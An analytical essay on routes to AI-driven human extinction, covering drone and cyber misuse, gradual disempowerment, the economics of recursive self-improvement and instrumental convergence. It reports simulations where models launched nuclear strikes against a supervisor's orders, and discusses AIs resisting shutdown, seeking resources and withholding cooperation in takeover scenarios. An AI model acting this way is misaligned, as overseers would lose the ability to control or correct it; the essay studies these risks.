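Production is the main obstacle to killing everyone with drones. Maas and colleagues repeat a calculation by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who supposed that a killer drone might cost $100 and succeed half the time. Killing 100,000 people would then take 200,000 drones, or $20 million, which he doubled to allow for delivery. At the same rates, killing 8.2 billion people would take 16.4 billion drones and about $3.3 trillion. A group of rich states could raise the money over some years, but current industry could not make that many drones in a realistic time. Maas and colleagues cite a forecast that consumers will buy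 9.6 million drones a year by 2030, and making 16.4 billion at that rate would take about 1,700 years. They also cite a 2019 forecast that the world's armed forces would buy only 2,000 attack drones in a decade. The war in Ukraine has made that forecast useless as a guide to demand, so the present limit on production could change.

The calculation also overstates the threat from drones by assuming that the last person is as easy to kill as the first. Small drones have short ranges, and people can shoot them down, jam them or stay indoors. Maas and colleagues doubted that swarms would kill even a million people in the near future. In a separate study that they cite, Turchin thought swarms could become a global catastrophe only if more advanced AI came late, drones became extremely cheap, defences fell behind, and armies adopted swarms as a main offensive weapon. Even then he thought an existential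 catastrophe unlikely. Maas and colleagues worry more about drones that carry something worse, such as a biological weapon, though in that case the danger comes mainly from the weapon.

### Winning without self-improvement

So far AI has only made familiar kinds of attack easier. But Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, argued in 2016 that an AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage with little or no self-improvement, according to Turchin and Denkenberger's summary. To win a contest, an AI only has to be better at whatever decides it. It might be very good at producing weapons or at strategy, even if it is no good at AI research.

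A state could use such a system in at least two ways. It could speed up work on another military technology, such as biotechnology, until its rivals could not counter it. Or a nuclear superpower could use AI to help its intelligence agencies, which can already draw on money, information and armed forces. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that planners might treat world politics as a board game, since AI already beats people at several board games.

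The comparison with board games is weak, because chess and Go have fixed rules and a board both players can see, while governments hide their strength and change the rules when they are losing. A nuclear state that has been outplayed in every other respect can also still destroy the winner, as long as some of its weapons survive. That is why tracking submarines matters so much. If cheap underwater drones could follow all of them, narrow AI would have removed the main obstacle to a decisive advantage. A rival that merely believed this was about to happen might strike first.

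Turchin and Denkenberger accept that such an advantage would be less overwhelming than a superintelligence's, and that its owner might have to fight a war or build dangerous weapons to use it. Most of the extinction risk comes from that war or those weapons, because a victorious government has little reason to kill its own citizens. It could use surveillance to rule the whole world as a dictatorship. Turchin and Denkenberger think such a society would be fragile and might collapse completely, but people have survived the collapse of many states.

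The argument is more worrying if the AI has roughly human abilities in every area. Turchin and Denkenberger consider a system that has a model of itself and a drive to survive but for some reason does not improve itself. It might have its own motives, so it would not need a cult to supply them, and with enough robots it could search for survivors after its human allies were dead. But it would have to acquire and maintain those robots without the large lead over humans that self-improvement might give it.

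### Several disasters at once

Each of the four routes would probably leave some people alive. Turchin and Denkenberger accept that a computer virus affecting a single domain would not cause extinction, but they argue that disasters could happen together. Many viruses might appear at once, or one might infect almost every computerised system. If its makers had designed it to do as much damage as possible, the result could be a global catastrophe.

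As with successive plagues, combining different disasters adds little to the death toll if they all spare the same people. If a pandemic, an infrastructure failure and a nuclear war each killed 99% of those exposed to it, 8,200 people would survive if the effects were independent, but 82 million would if each disaster spared the same people. The number would probably be closer to 82 million, because a remote farming community is safer from infection, has few computers to lose and is a poor target for a missile.

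A combination is much more dangerous if one of its parts reaches those villages. For example, smoke from burning cities could cool farms that had escaped the pandemic. Maas and colleagues also mention that if the world had come to rely on artificially cooling the planet, attackers could use drones to stop the programme, and temperatures would rebound.

Turchin and Denkenberger also compare civilisation to a body, in which a very small injury can kill every cell. The comparison exaggerates the present danger because cells cannot live alone, whereas people can still grow food without a power grid, though not enough for 8 billion. It would become more accurate if farming everywhere came to depend on the same machines and nobody remembered how to manage without them. Grey and Segerie give an "extremely low probability" to a collapse from which humanity never recovers, but they take this from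 Rodriguez's work, so it is not an independent estimate.

It is also hard to see who would organise all of this. A state would try to spare its own people, and a small cult would need to succeed at several difficult projects on the same day. An unplanned chain of events is more believable. For example, a country could mistake a cyberattack for the start of a nuclear strike, the resulting war could destroy hospitals, and a disease could then spread unchecked. That could kill billions, but no one would be trying to find and kill the survivors. Sudden extinction through narrow AI therefore looks possible in principle but unlikely.

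### Would aligned AI help?

Alignment helps against someone using AI to design a pathogen only if it makes the AI refuse instead of obey. The refusal has to hold for every capable system the attacker can get, including any that people can copy and alter. The classifiers that were absent from the laboratory trial are a separate layer of protection, but they are no defence against whoever controls the system, because that person can leave them off.

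Alignment is of little use against a military computer virus or a drone army under a murderous government, although well-aligned drones might question an order that was plainly a mistake. It also would not stop a state from using an obedient system to gain a decisive advantage. The useful measures in these cases are older ones, such as arms control, secure software and limits on who can command machines and how many they can command.

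Nuclear command is the most complicated case. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations with 12 models, including Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o1, in which models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. Better reasoning did not solve the problem. An AI that reliably obeyed would not launch against orders, but in Petrov's position it would have passed the false warning up the chain. His post required the judgement to distrust the instruments. Claude's restraint varied with the language of the prompt, which suggests that developers cannot yet count on training to supply that judgement.

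### The cost of holding AI back

Delaying more powerful AI for several decades, perhaps out of fear of superintelligence, would leave the world exposed to biohackers and mature nanotechnology if, as Turchin and Denkenberger believe, superintelligence is the best way to control them. Some of the sudden routes to extinction also become more dangerous over time, because the number of machines that a computer virus could turn against people keeps growing.

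Their remedy is a global control system with some limited form of superintelligence, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel called an "AI Nanny". They admit that a government built on narrow AI for the same purpose could become an oppressive dictatorship. It is not obvious why a more capable system would be safer. The argument also assumes that nothing less would work, but ordinary defences against bioterrorism, which don't need superintelligence, would also reduce the danger.

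Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics over the coming century works out at about 0.03% a year. If those were the only other danger, and a superintelligence would end it, delaying superintelligence by a year would be worthwhile whenever the extra safety work cut its chance of causing extinction by more than 0.03 percentage points. That threshold is low for anyone who puts the risk from superintelligence at several per cent and thinks more time would help. It would be higher if biotechnology becomes more dangerous each year, as Turchin and Denkenberger expect, and a delay that nobody uses for safety work would not meet it.

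## Could people be displaced slowly, without a takeover?

Narrow AI could also endanger humanity without a sudden disaster. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that competition and a shrinking habitat threaten a species more than direct killing does, and they think something similar could happen to people if human labour lost its value. Their main example, taken from the writer Scott Alexander, is an automated economy that would keep running although no person benefited from it. Market forces would gradually push people out without anyone having to plan it, and humanity could be an endangered species in about 100 years.

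Each step could be voluntary because someone would earn money by taking it. Turchin and Denkenberger compare the process to Bitcoin, whose network already pays people to build the machinery it runs on. A system could similarly pay people to make other people unnecessary. They add that capitalism might do this in some sense, although competition law and welfare states restrain it.

### Losing influence by consent

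In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how people might lose control while life seemed to be improving. Trial and error works best on goals that are quick to measure. A campaign can easily test which messages win votes, but not which ones help voters judge whether the candidate deserves their vote. AI would make measurable goals far easier to pursue, so society would achieve more of them at the expense of what it wants. Police forces might reduce reported crime partly by suppressing complaints. Investors might own companies that grew richer on paper while advisers misled them about what the money achieved.

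People would notice some of these problems and fix them, until the repairs also became too complicated for human reasoning. Everyone might never agree that things had gone wrong, since people really would be getting richer for a while. A country that held back would fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". He also describes a sudden version which, unlike the whimper, requires AI that seeks influence for itself. In that version, AI systems that have gained influence by being useful stop cooperating during a crisis, when the world depends on them too heavily to recover.

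*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why institutions might stop serving people even if nobody wanted them to. Institutions now serve people partly because they need them. A company needs workers, so it has to pay them, and they can strike. A government needs taxpayers, so it gains when its people are healthy and educated. A ruler needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. AI that could work, generate tax revenue and fight would make institutions need people less. The right to vote might last longer, because it doesn't depend on being useful, but elections would have less influence if politicians relied on AI to write laws and interpret existing ones.

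Culture has a similar safeguard. Beliefs that ruined the people who held them used to die out, because a society needed productive members to survive. If machines did the work, a society could survive even as harmful beliefs spread among its people. Losses in one area would also make it harder to recover in another. People without wages would have less money to spend on politics, and a government that did not need them would have less reason to protect their income.

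Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people control a shrinking share of a growing world but could still live well, from absolute disempowerment, in which they lose the ability to secure even what they need.

The early steps might look like ordinary competition. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues (2026) expect people to compete against teams of humans and AI before competing against AI alone. They also caution that deferring to an AI isn't necessarily disempowering. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people routinely delegate decisions and keep the ability to change the rules. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it.

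### Farmland for machines

Critch and Tsimerman describe a scenario in which a machine economy starves people, although nobody set out to kill them. In 2026 many industries hand their business correspondence to language models. Humanoid robots become common from 2027, help with laundry, deliveries and accounts, and soon make up perhaps 2% of the human-shaped figures in big cities. They are patient and keep secrets, so many people come to think of them as friends. By 2028 or 2029 people widely debate whether robots deserve moral rights. Many robots argue that they are sentient because people have trained or asked them to, and one country after another grants them rights. AI also enters politics, at first by advising politicians who all but promise to do whatever it recommends. The economy improves, and people in many regions benefit.

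In this scenario, robots join the workforce in 2030 as legal persons, with pledges to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. They soon dominate as workers, customers and voters, and the stock market comes to depend on industries in which robots serve robots. Farmland then earns more from solar panels than from crops, so food runs short. Some regions fill with pollution that poisons people but not machines. By this time protesters have no economic or political power, and machines kill the violent ones as pests. Most of the remaining people die within a few years, mainly from hunger.

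The order of events in this scenario matters more than its very fast timetable. Robots could outvote people, or use their own money to outbid them for land, only if people had first given them the right to vote and own property. That step is the least certain in the scenario, and it might seem the most generous at the time.

### From powerlessness to extinction

Disempowerment need not lead to extinction. Christiano's "whimper" scenario ends with people spreading through the stars, although their present values no longer have much influence. Even in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, the machine economy kills only "most" of the remaining people.

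To kill everyone, a machine economy would have to occupy all the habitable land or make it uninhabitable. Occupying all of it by accident would be difficult. If 5,000 people were enough to sustain a population, and each needed a hectare of farmland, they could live on 50 square kilometres, or about one part in three million of the Earth's land. Covering one remaining cold valley with solar panels would add very little to the machine economy's energy supply.

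Industry would be more dangerous if it poisoned the atmosphere or heated the planet as a side effect, because that damage would reach that valley too. An economy with no human workers or customers would lose nothing when people died. Slow disempowerment could therefore end in extinction, but only if industry grew large enough to change the whole planet and nobody could still stop it.

### Fewer births

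Turchin and Denkenberger also suggest that humanity might die out because people come to prefer AI-made entertainment to ordinary life. People who had lost their jobs, lived on a basic income and felt useless might find such entertainment more rewarding, perhaps combined with drugs or changes to the brain. They would die younger and have fewer children. Turchin and Denkenberger see an early sign of this in Japan's hikikomori, people who withdraw from social life. This is weak evidence, since hikikomori are a small minority and birth rates have fallen in many countries for other reasons.

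Falling births would also take a long time to cause extinction. If women had one child each on average, every generation would be about half the size of the one before. At that rate, 8.2 billion people would become 5,000 after about 21 generations, or around 600 years. Meanwhile, communities that rejected the new entertainment and kept having large families would make up a growing share of the population. To cause extinction, the entertainment would have to keep births low in every culture for centuries.

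Critch and Tsimerman leave out falling births because, they say, abrupt deaths are arguably more urgent to prevent. This omission doesn't imply that the slower route to extinction is impossible, and they apologise in case leaving births out is a moral failing.

### Ownership, food and warnings

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson (2025) accepts that people may stop earning wages but doubts they would lose control of the money. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs earn wages, competition might push those wages down to subsistence level, because companies can quickly add computing power to run more AI workers. Governments could also tax AI income heavily. People would remain the main customers, so producers would still have to please them.

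This protects only people who own something. Davidson thinks a small fraction of humanity would hold most of the wealth, so everyone else would need a share of it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution would leave people without economic power dependent on a government that no longer depended on them. They would have to rely on their votes to influence it, without the leverage that strikes and tax revenue used to give them.

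Feeding everyone might be cheap in a much larger economy. If a basic diet costs $3 a day, feeding 8.2 billion people costs about $9 trillion a year. That is a large share of today's world economy of somewhat more than $100 trillion, but less than 1% of one ten times as big. But economic growth could make food more expensive if machines compete with farms for land and energy, as happens in Critch and Tsimerman's story. Even then, wealthy owners could feed themselves, so their neglect of everyone else would be a mass killing but not extinction.

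Davidson also expects aligned AI to warn people in time. The leaders of a few powerful states and AI companies could ask truthful systems where their policies were heading, and there are few enough of these leaders to reach an agreement. A gradual problem would also give people time to study it and respond. In notes he calls very rough, he guesses that a scenario in which every human loses power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

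A warning helps only if people are willing to listen and able to act on it. Suppose one company tells its AI to win by any means, while a rival keeps its human managers in charge. If the managers need days for decisions that AI makes in seconds, the cautious company may fail, leaving the one whose managers gave up control. Regulation could prevent this by imposing the same limits on both companies, but rival countries would need to agree on similar limits.

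Davidson tried to make the strongest case that the threat is real and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, there are about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs. People who let AIs pursue some of their own aims gain an advantage over their neighbours and adopt beliefs that justify doing so. They come to prefer AIs that play down the long-term danger, and companies supply them. More cautious people keep some wealth, but their share shrinks. The scenario requires AI that is somewhat misaligned but does not seek power. Davidson doubts that AI would stay that way, since millions of very capable AIs would be working on alignment in the meantime.

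He also questions whether handing decisions to aligned AI would be a loss, because it might make better decisions than people. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly describes how humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI. These are good answers to the idea that all delegation is dangerous, but they depend on the AI continuing to serve people. If people were wrong about its aims and could not take their power back, they would be unable to correct the mistake.

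The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that people in the gradual scenarios hardly resist. The scenarios include feedback that makes each problem worse but leave out feedback that might slow it down, such as political movements and organised opposition. He argues that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause serious social conflict before it arrived. Such conflict makes a smooth decline less likely, though it doesn't make the future safe. Resistance would also have to come early, while the economy still needs workers and they can strike. By the time people protest in Critch and Tsimerman's story, the economy no longer needs anything they could withhold.

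### Signs of displacement

Business adoption of AI and the employment of young workers are weak evidence about whether people are starting to be displaced. A company can use AI in every department and still be controlled by its human owners. If businesses hire fewer young people, the cause might be AI or a weak economy, and in either case those people can still vote. Steady employment would not refute the argument either, because it concerns a time when machines do nearly every job better than people. Better evidence would be the share of income that goes to people and whether governments can still reverse a decision to automate. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want researchers to estimate disempowerment itself, and they also want measures to limit AI's influence and strengthen people's.

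Slow displacement is also hard to place at a single point on Turchin and Denkenberger's timeline. Their table puts unemployment under current narrow AI, the automated economy and the addictive drug under the robotic brains that come next, and the replacement of humans by robots under young AI. They think people could decline in this way if superintelligent AI never appeared, or if it appeared without transforming the world. No AI would have to improve itself, escape or rebel. The process could still have the same outcome as a takeover, but it would have no clear date. It could also make a deliberate takeover easier, since an AI that already ran the factories and the army would have much less to seize.

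## How would AI improve itself, and how fast is it doing so now?

Unlike the routes described so far, Turchin and Denkenberger's middle stage requires an AI that can improve itself. The speed of that improvement determines how long people have to notice a dangerous system and stop it.

Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. In the 2000s Yudkowsky popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" and imagined a program that rewrites its own code, with each version better at this than the last. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described the speed at which intelligence grows as the effort spent on improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. An AI that works on AI adds to the effort as it gets better. But the resistance may rise too, since researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so Good was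 too certain that an explosion would follow.

The language models of 2026 can help improve AI by doing the work of the people who train models. They can write code, filter data, design practice problems, run experiments and interpret the results. This produces a better model, which can then do a larger share of the work on the next one. Models don't rewrite themselves in the way Yudkowsky imagined, because they consist of billions of numbers that emerge from training, and nobody knows how to make a model much cleverer by editing those numbers directly.

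### The loop in two equations

AI companies can improve their software (the methods they use to train and run AI) much faster than anyone can build chip factories and data centres. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) therefore focuses on whether AI progress could keep accelerating through software improvements alone.

The simplest version holds computing power fixed. Let *S* be the level of software, measured by how much useful work the same computers can do with it, and let *R* be all the research done so far. Then

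*S* = *R*^*r*

where *r* is the return to research. If *r* is 1, doubling the total research doubles the level of software. If *r* is higher, software more than doubles. When AI does all the research, better software means faster research, so in suitable units

d*R*/d*t* = *S*

To double *S*, the AI has to multiply *R* by 2^(1/*r*). Research accumulates at a rate of *R*^*r*, so a doubling that starts from *R* takes time proportional to *R*^(1−*r*). The next doubling starts from a total 2^(1/*r*) times as large, so it takes 2^((1−*r*)/*r*) times as long.

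| Return to research (*r*) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | About 1.35 times as long | Progress slows down |
| 1 | The same | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.2 | About 0.89 times as long | Progress speeds up |

At *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many would fit into about nine times the length of the first. Real software would reach some limit before then. The acceleration is also more gradual than the word "explosion" suggests. Software would have to become a million times better (20 doublings) for progress to become ten times as fast. At *r* = 2, a hundredfold improvement would be enough.

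AI could still be dangerous with a return below 1, because the value of *r* does not determine how long the first doubling takes. In September 2026, 22 researchers published a paper on this subject. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes Claude. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper, only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and copies of an AI could add the equivalent of millions more. A jump of that size might produce several quick doublings before diminishing returns slowed progress. Even that short burst could be as bad for people trying to contain a young AI as growth that never slowed.

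### Estimates of the return to research

Economists can estimate *r* from history by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that both grow roughly threefold per year, which makes *r* about 1, the boundary between progress that speeds up and progress that slows down.

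Estimates of *r* fall above or below 1 depending on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study that found AI software improving 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. If research effort triples each year, those rates imply an *r* of about 0.4 and 0.8. Another estimate, covering every part of the training process, puts the improvement at tenfold a year, which implies an *r* of about 2.1. Research effort may also be growing faster than before. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster but software progress has not sped up, *r* is lower than these estimates suggest.

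In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has needed more and more research, which counts against expecting an intelligence explosion. But those industries did not have a product that could do the research. Their record is therefore evidence about how quickly ideas get harder to find, but not about the whole feedback loop in which AI does the research that improves AI.

### Would the computers run out?

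Historical estimates of *r* come from years in which AI companies hired more people and also bought far more computers, so they may not apply if the number of researchers rises a thousandfold and the number of computers stays the same. AI research consists largely of experiments, which need computers. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of models and the rest for experiments.

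One study found that salaries make up roughly a third of the cost of training AI models. For a rough calculation, suppose that labour makes up a third of research costs too, and contributes to research in the same proportion. If the number of experiments is fixed, doubling the labour raises total research effort by only about 26%. The loop would then speed up only if *r* were above 3, instead of above 1.

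Better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same computers could run more of them. This would loosen the limit if small experiments are good enough, but it would help much less if discoveries must be tested on models as large as the newest ones. Two of Cunningham's co-authors, Whitfill and Wu, had earlier looked at how companies responded to changes in relative prices to try to measure how easily labour can replace experiments, but their results were inconclusive. AI companies could learn more by giving some teams extra staff and others extra computing power, but this would be expensive.

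There are other ways for the loop to stall:

- **Low ceilings.** If a piece of code already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, no amount of research can do more than double its speed.
- **Uneven progress.** If training has two equally expensive parts and AI makes one of them free, the total cost falls only by half.
- **Data.** Some capabilities may depend on good examples more than on clever algorithms, although AI could help to produce the examples.
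- **Waiting.** Training a large model takes three months or more, whoever designed it.

The risk of extinction depends partly on how evenly AI improves. An AI might become very good at tasks with easily checked results, such as making code run faster, but remain mediocre at strategy or dealing with people. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would not immediately produce an AI that could fight for its survival, but it could spread to other abilities if the narrow system discovered, for instance, a way for models to learn from very few examples.

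In practice, computing power is growing too. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) report in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. They estimate that, with better algorithms and refinements made after training, AI has improved as if that computation were growing more than 30-fold a year. Better AI also earns money that pays for more chips. This economic loop could keep AI advancing quickly even if the software loop were too weak to sustain itself, but it works more slowly, and local opposition to data centres or a shortage of power could interrupt it.

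### One project or several

The speed of a take-off does not determine whether one project wins or several compete. Speed depends on how quickly research improves AI, while the number of projects depends on who has the chips, staff and money, and on whether rivals can copy the leader's discoveries. For example, a country with a monopoly on advanced chips could face no competition even if its take-off lasted years.

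Faster progress makes a lead matter more. If progress became ten times as fast, a company three months ahead of its rivals would have a lead equal to two and a half years of progress at the old pace. GovAI warns that this could make modest leads decisive, which would increase the pressure on everyone to race. In the two-equation model, the leader pulls further ahead only if *r* is above 1. If *r* is below 1, the gap narrows because the leader reaches the harder discoveries first.

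Turchin and Denkenberger's baseline scenario, in which one AI quickly outpaces the rest, therefore requires a fast take-off and a leader that keeps its discoveries secret and prevents rivals from stealing the model.

### What AI does in the laboratories

Anthropic reported that in August 2026 Claude completed 26% of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The company used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure needs an outside check. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) reports that AI wrote a few per cent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compared Claude with human researchers at choosing the next step in a research project. Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice half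 the time, and by April 2026 the newer Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

In September 2026 OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to complete. Pachocki had predicted this for late 2026 and full automation by 2028 (Lermen, 2026).

OpenAI's researchers seem to find coding agents useful. The median researcher's daily spending on them rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Most of the increase came after late July, when Willison guesses staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. The chart shows how much computing researchers used and doesn't measure how much they discovered.

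METR, a research organisation outside the AI companies, tests how much AI can do without help. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview later reached at least 16 hours.

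That is near the limit of what the measure can show. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length, and a correction in March 2026 had already lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. A 50% success rate also means someone has to find out which half of the work is wrong. This is easy on a test with an automatic score, but in research it can take up most of the work.

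Cunningham and colleagues report that, in the companies' own tests of AI research skills, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems but solve few complex debugging problems. According to Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere*, Anthropic distinguishes between running an experiment that people have defined and deciding which research goals are worth pursuing.

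### The sceptics

Experts at a July 2025 workshop hosted by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, disagreed about what such evidence means. Some saw it as the beginning of fully automated research, others as an ordinary extension of the tools programmers have always used.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argued that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement. He wrote that gains in experiments were modest and levelled off after one or two cycles, and that people had devised every major advance. He also noted that annual spending on AI research had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on a widely used test called MMLU had shrunk from 16.1 points to 3.6. The shrinking gains are poor evidence of a slowdown, because scores cannot exceed 100% and gains must shrink as models approach that limit. His point about experiments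 levelling off is stronger, but he made it before AI took on most of the 2026 work.

In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) suggest why even impressive results might not last. They compare an AI agent to a robot that picks the apples within easy reach. The harvest jumps at first, but once the low branches are bare, it depends again on whoever can climb. A burst of discoveries by AI is therefore weak evidence of a lasting acceleration unless later generations of AI can solve harder problems.

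Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, made the sceptical case again in late September, when the companies' newest claims were already public.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

AI can do a large share of a laboratory's work without greatly speeding up its progress. If AI did 26% of the work without taking any staff time, and the staff spent that time on the rest, the laboratory would get about 35% more done. A shortage of computers would reduce the gain. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its own pace of progress, which is consistent with this arithmetic.

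Cunningham and colleagues asked when AI progress would accelerate without any growth in human labour or computing power. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They multiply three numbers: the return to research, the extra research effort that comes from more capable AI, and the extra capability that comes from more efficient software. Progress would accelerate if the product is above 1. They put the return to research at 1 and the effect of software on capability at 6.5. Each additional point on the index, which is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, would therefore have to raise research effort by at least about 15%.

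They then estimated the actual increase. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no convincing evidence that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, which is below the 15% threshold. To reach the threshold, the staff would have had to become about nine times as productive.

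The fourfold figure is very likely too high, since it comes from people's own impressions, and labour is only one of the things that research needs. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2–4% a point over the same range. The threshold is also uncertain. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold falls to about 7%, and an increase of 9% would exceed it. On these numbers, the loop sustains itself only if the most generous estimates of software progress and productivity are both right.

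The 9% is also an average over about a year and a half, and the latest improvements may have added more than earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill wrote that none of the reasons to expect a stall is overwhelming and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors put more weight on that possibility. They estimate, according to Exame, that if nothing blocked the process, progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months, so that a year's research would take about five weeks. In the two-equation model, the first doubling would then have to take about two months at *r* = 1.2, or about six months at *r* = 2. Software that improves threefold a year doubles every seven and a half months. The estimate therefore depends on a high return to research, or on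 a sudden increase in speed when AI takes over the work. It also depends on a way around the three months of training, perhaps through improvements that don't require a new model.

The 22 researchers don't claim that this has started, but they think the newest systems are probably getting close to the turning point. According to Diario TI, they describe their evidence as preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect. Several of them work for companies that would benefit if people believed their products were about to transform the world. But the same researchers are also asking for auditors inside those companies and limits on how fast AI may improve, which suggests they aren't simply promoting those products.

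Experts and forecasters with strong track records were more doubtful a year earlier. In August 2025 METR asked them how likely it was that the growth of AI's effective computing power would triple in speed by 2029. The experts' median answer was 20%, and the forecasters' was 8%. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. That is a different prediction, since an AI could do this without being any faster than people.

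If the acceleration did come, people would still have to make decisions at about their usual speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the difficulty by imagining the twentieth century at ten times its actual pace, with the Cuban missile crisis lasting 31 hours.

### Where the first stage ends

Turchin and Denkenberger separate narrow AI from young AI at the point where self-improvement begins, but when that happens depends on the definition. According to METR, some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to its own development, while others reserve the term for a process that runs without people or for growth that keeps accelerating. Self-improvement is well under way at AI companies if any feedback counts, but it has not begun if it has to run without people, since Anthropic says it does not yet have a system that can design and develop its successor on its own.

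The seed AI at the start of the 2018 timeline improves itself with human help, which describes the AI laboratories of 2026 fairly well. But in the timeline, young AI is also slightly above human level in general, and a model can do a quarter of a company's research without being that good at everything else. The first stage therefore ends gradually, and AI companies are already in the transition. The dangers of narrow AI continue during this transition, because a cult or an army can misuse a system that is helping to build its successor.

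Gradual progress makes it harder to decide when to introduce stricter safeguards. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) suggests choosing some thresholds in advance. For example, if AI had substantially automated more than 50% of AI research, planners should stop assuming that very advanced AI is a long way off. Anthropic's 26% is about halfway to that threshold, although the two percentages may not measure the same thing. AI companies are best placed to track the trend, but each has a commercial reason not to publish its findings. For now, they could still slow the process by withholding computers from the AI systems doing the research, as long as those systems did nothing to prevent it.

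## Why would an AI turn against its developers?

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even an AI with a harmless goal would have motives to stay switched on and gather resources. These give it a reason to resist its developers. He called such motives "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of an AI that only wants to calculate the digits of pi. It would calculate more of them if it stayed switched on, if nobody changed its goal, and if it gained intelligence, better technology and more computers. The same five things would help an AI that made paperclips or cured diseases. A modest goal doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to gain resources. An AI whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips might, after making them, keep using resources to check its count if it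 had no reason to conserve them.

Bostrom also gave exceptions. An AI with reliable advisers may not need more intelligence, and one that needs partners may change its own goals so that they can trust it. Gathering resources may take more effort than it is worth until an AI has the technology to do it easily. An early AI would therefore usually have more reason to protect itself than to seize the world's raw materials.

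### Does a useful thing become a catastrophe?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power would help with most goals, that most intelligent agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He compares power to money, which helps with most goals, although few people rob banks to get it. Only the last claim leads to catastrophe, and he thinks the main arguments fail to establish it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly point out that a state can seek power without destroying every rival, because it may care at least a little about people in other countries.

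In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues argued mathematically that most goals favour avoiding shutdown. Suppose switching an AI off leads to one outcome, while leaving it on lets it choose between two others. If its preferences are random, being switched off is its favourite outcome only a third of the time. If staying on gives it 99 outcomes to choose from, the figure falls to 1%.

Thorstad replies by imagining a "Dreamland", which an AI can enter but never leave. It contains a huge number of states, but in all of them the AI does something harmless, such as counting sheep. By Turner's method of counting, most AIs would choose to go there. Dreamland is much like being switched off, so if it seems absurd that most AIs would choose it, the number of available states is a poor guide to what an AI would do. Thorstad adds that an AI acts on the goals it has, and that reshuffling those goals on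 paper doesn't reveal what they are.

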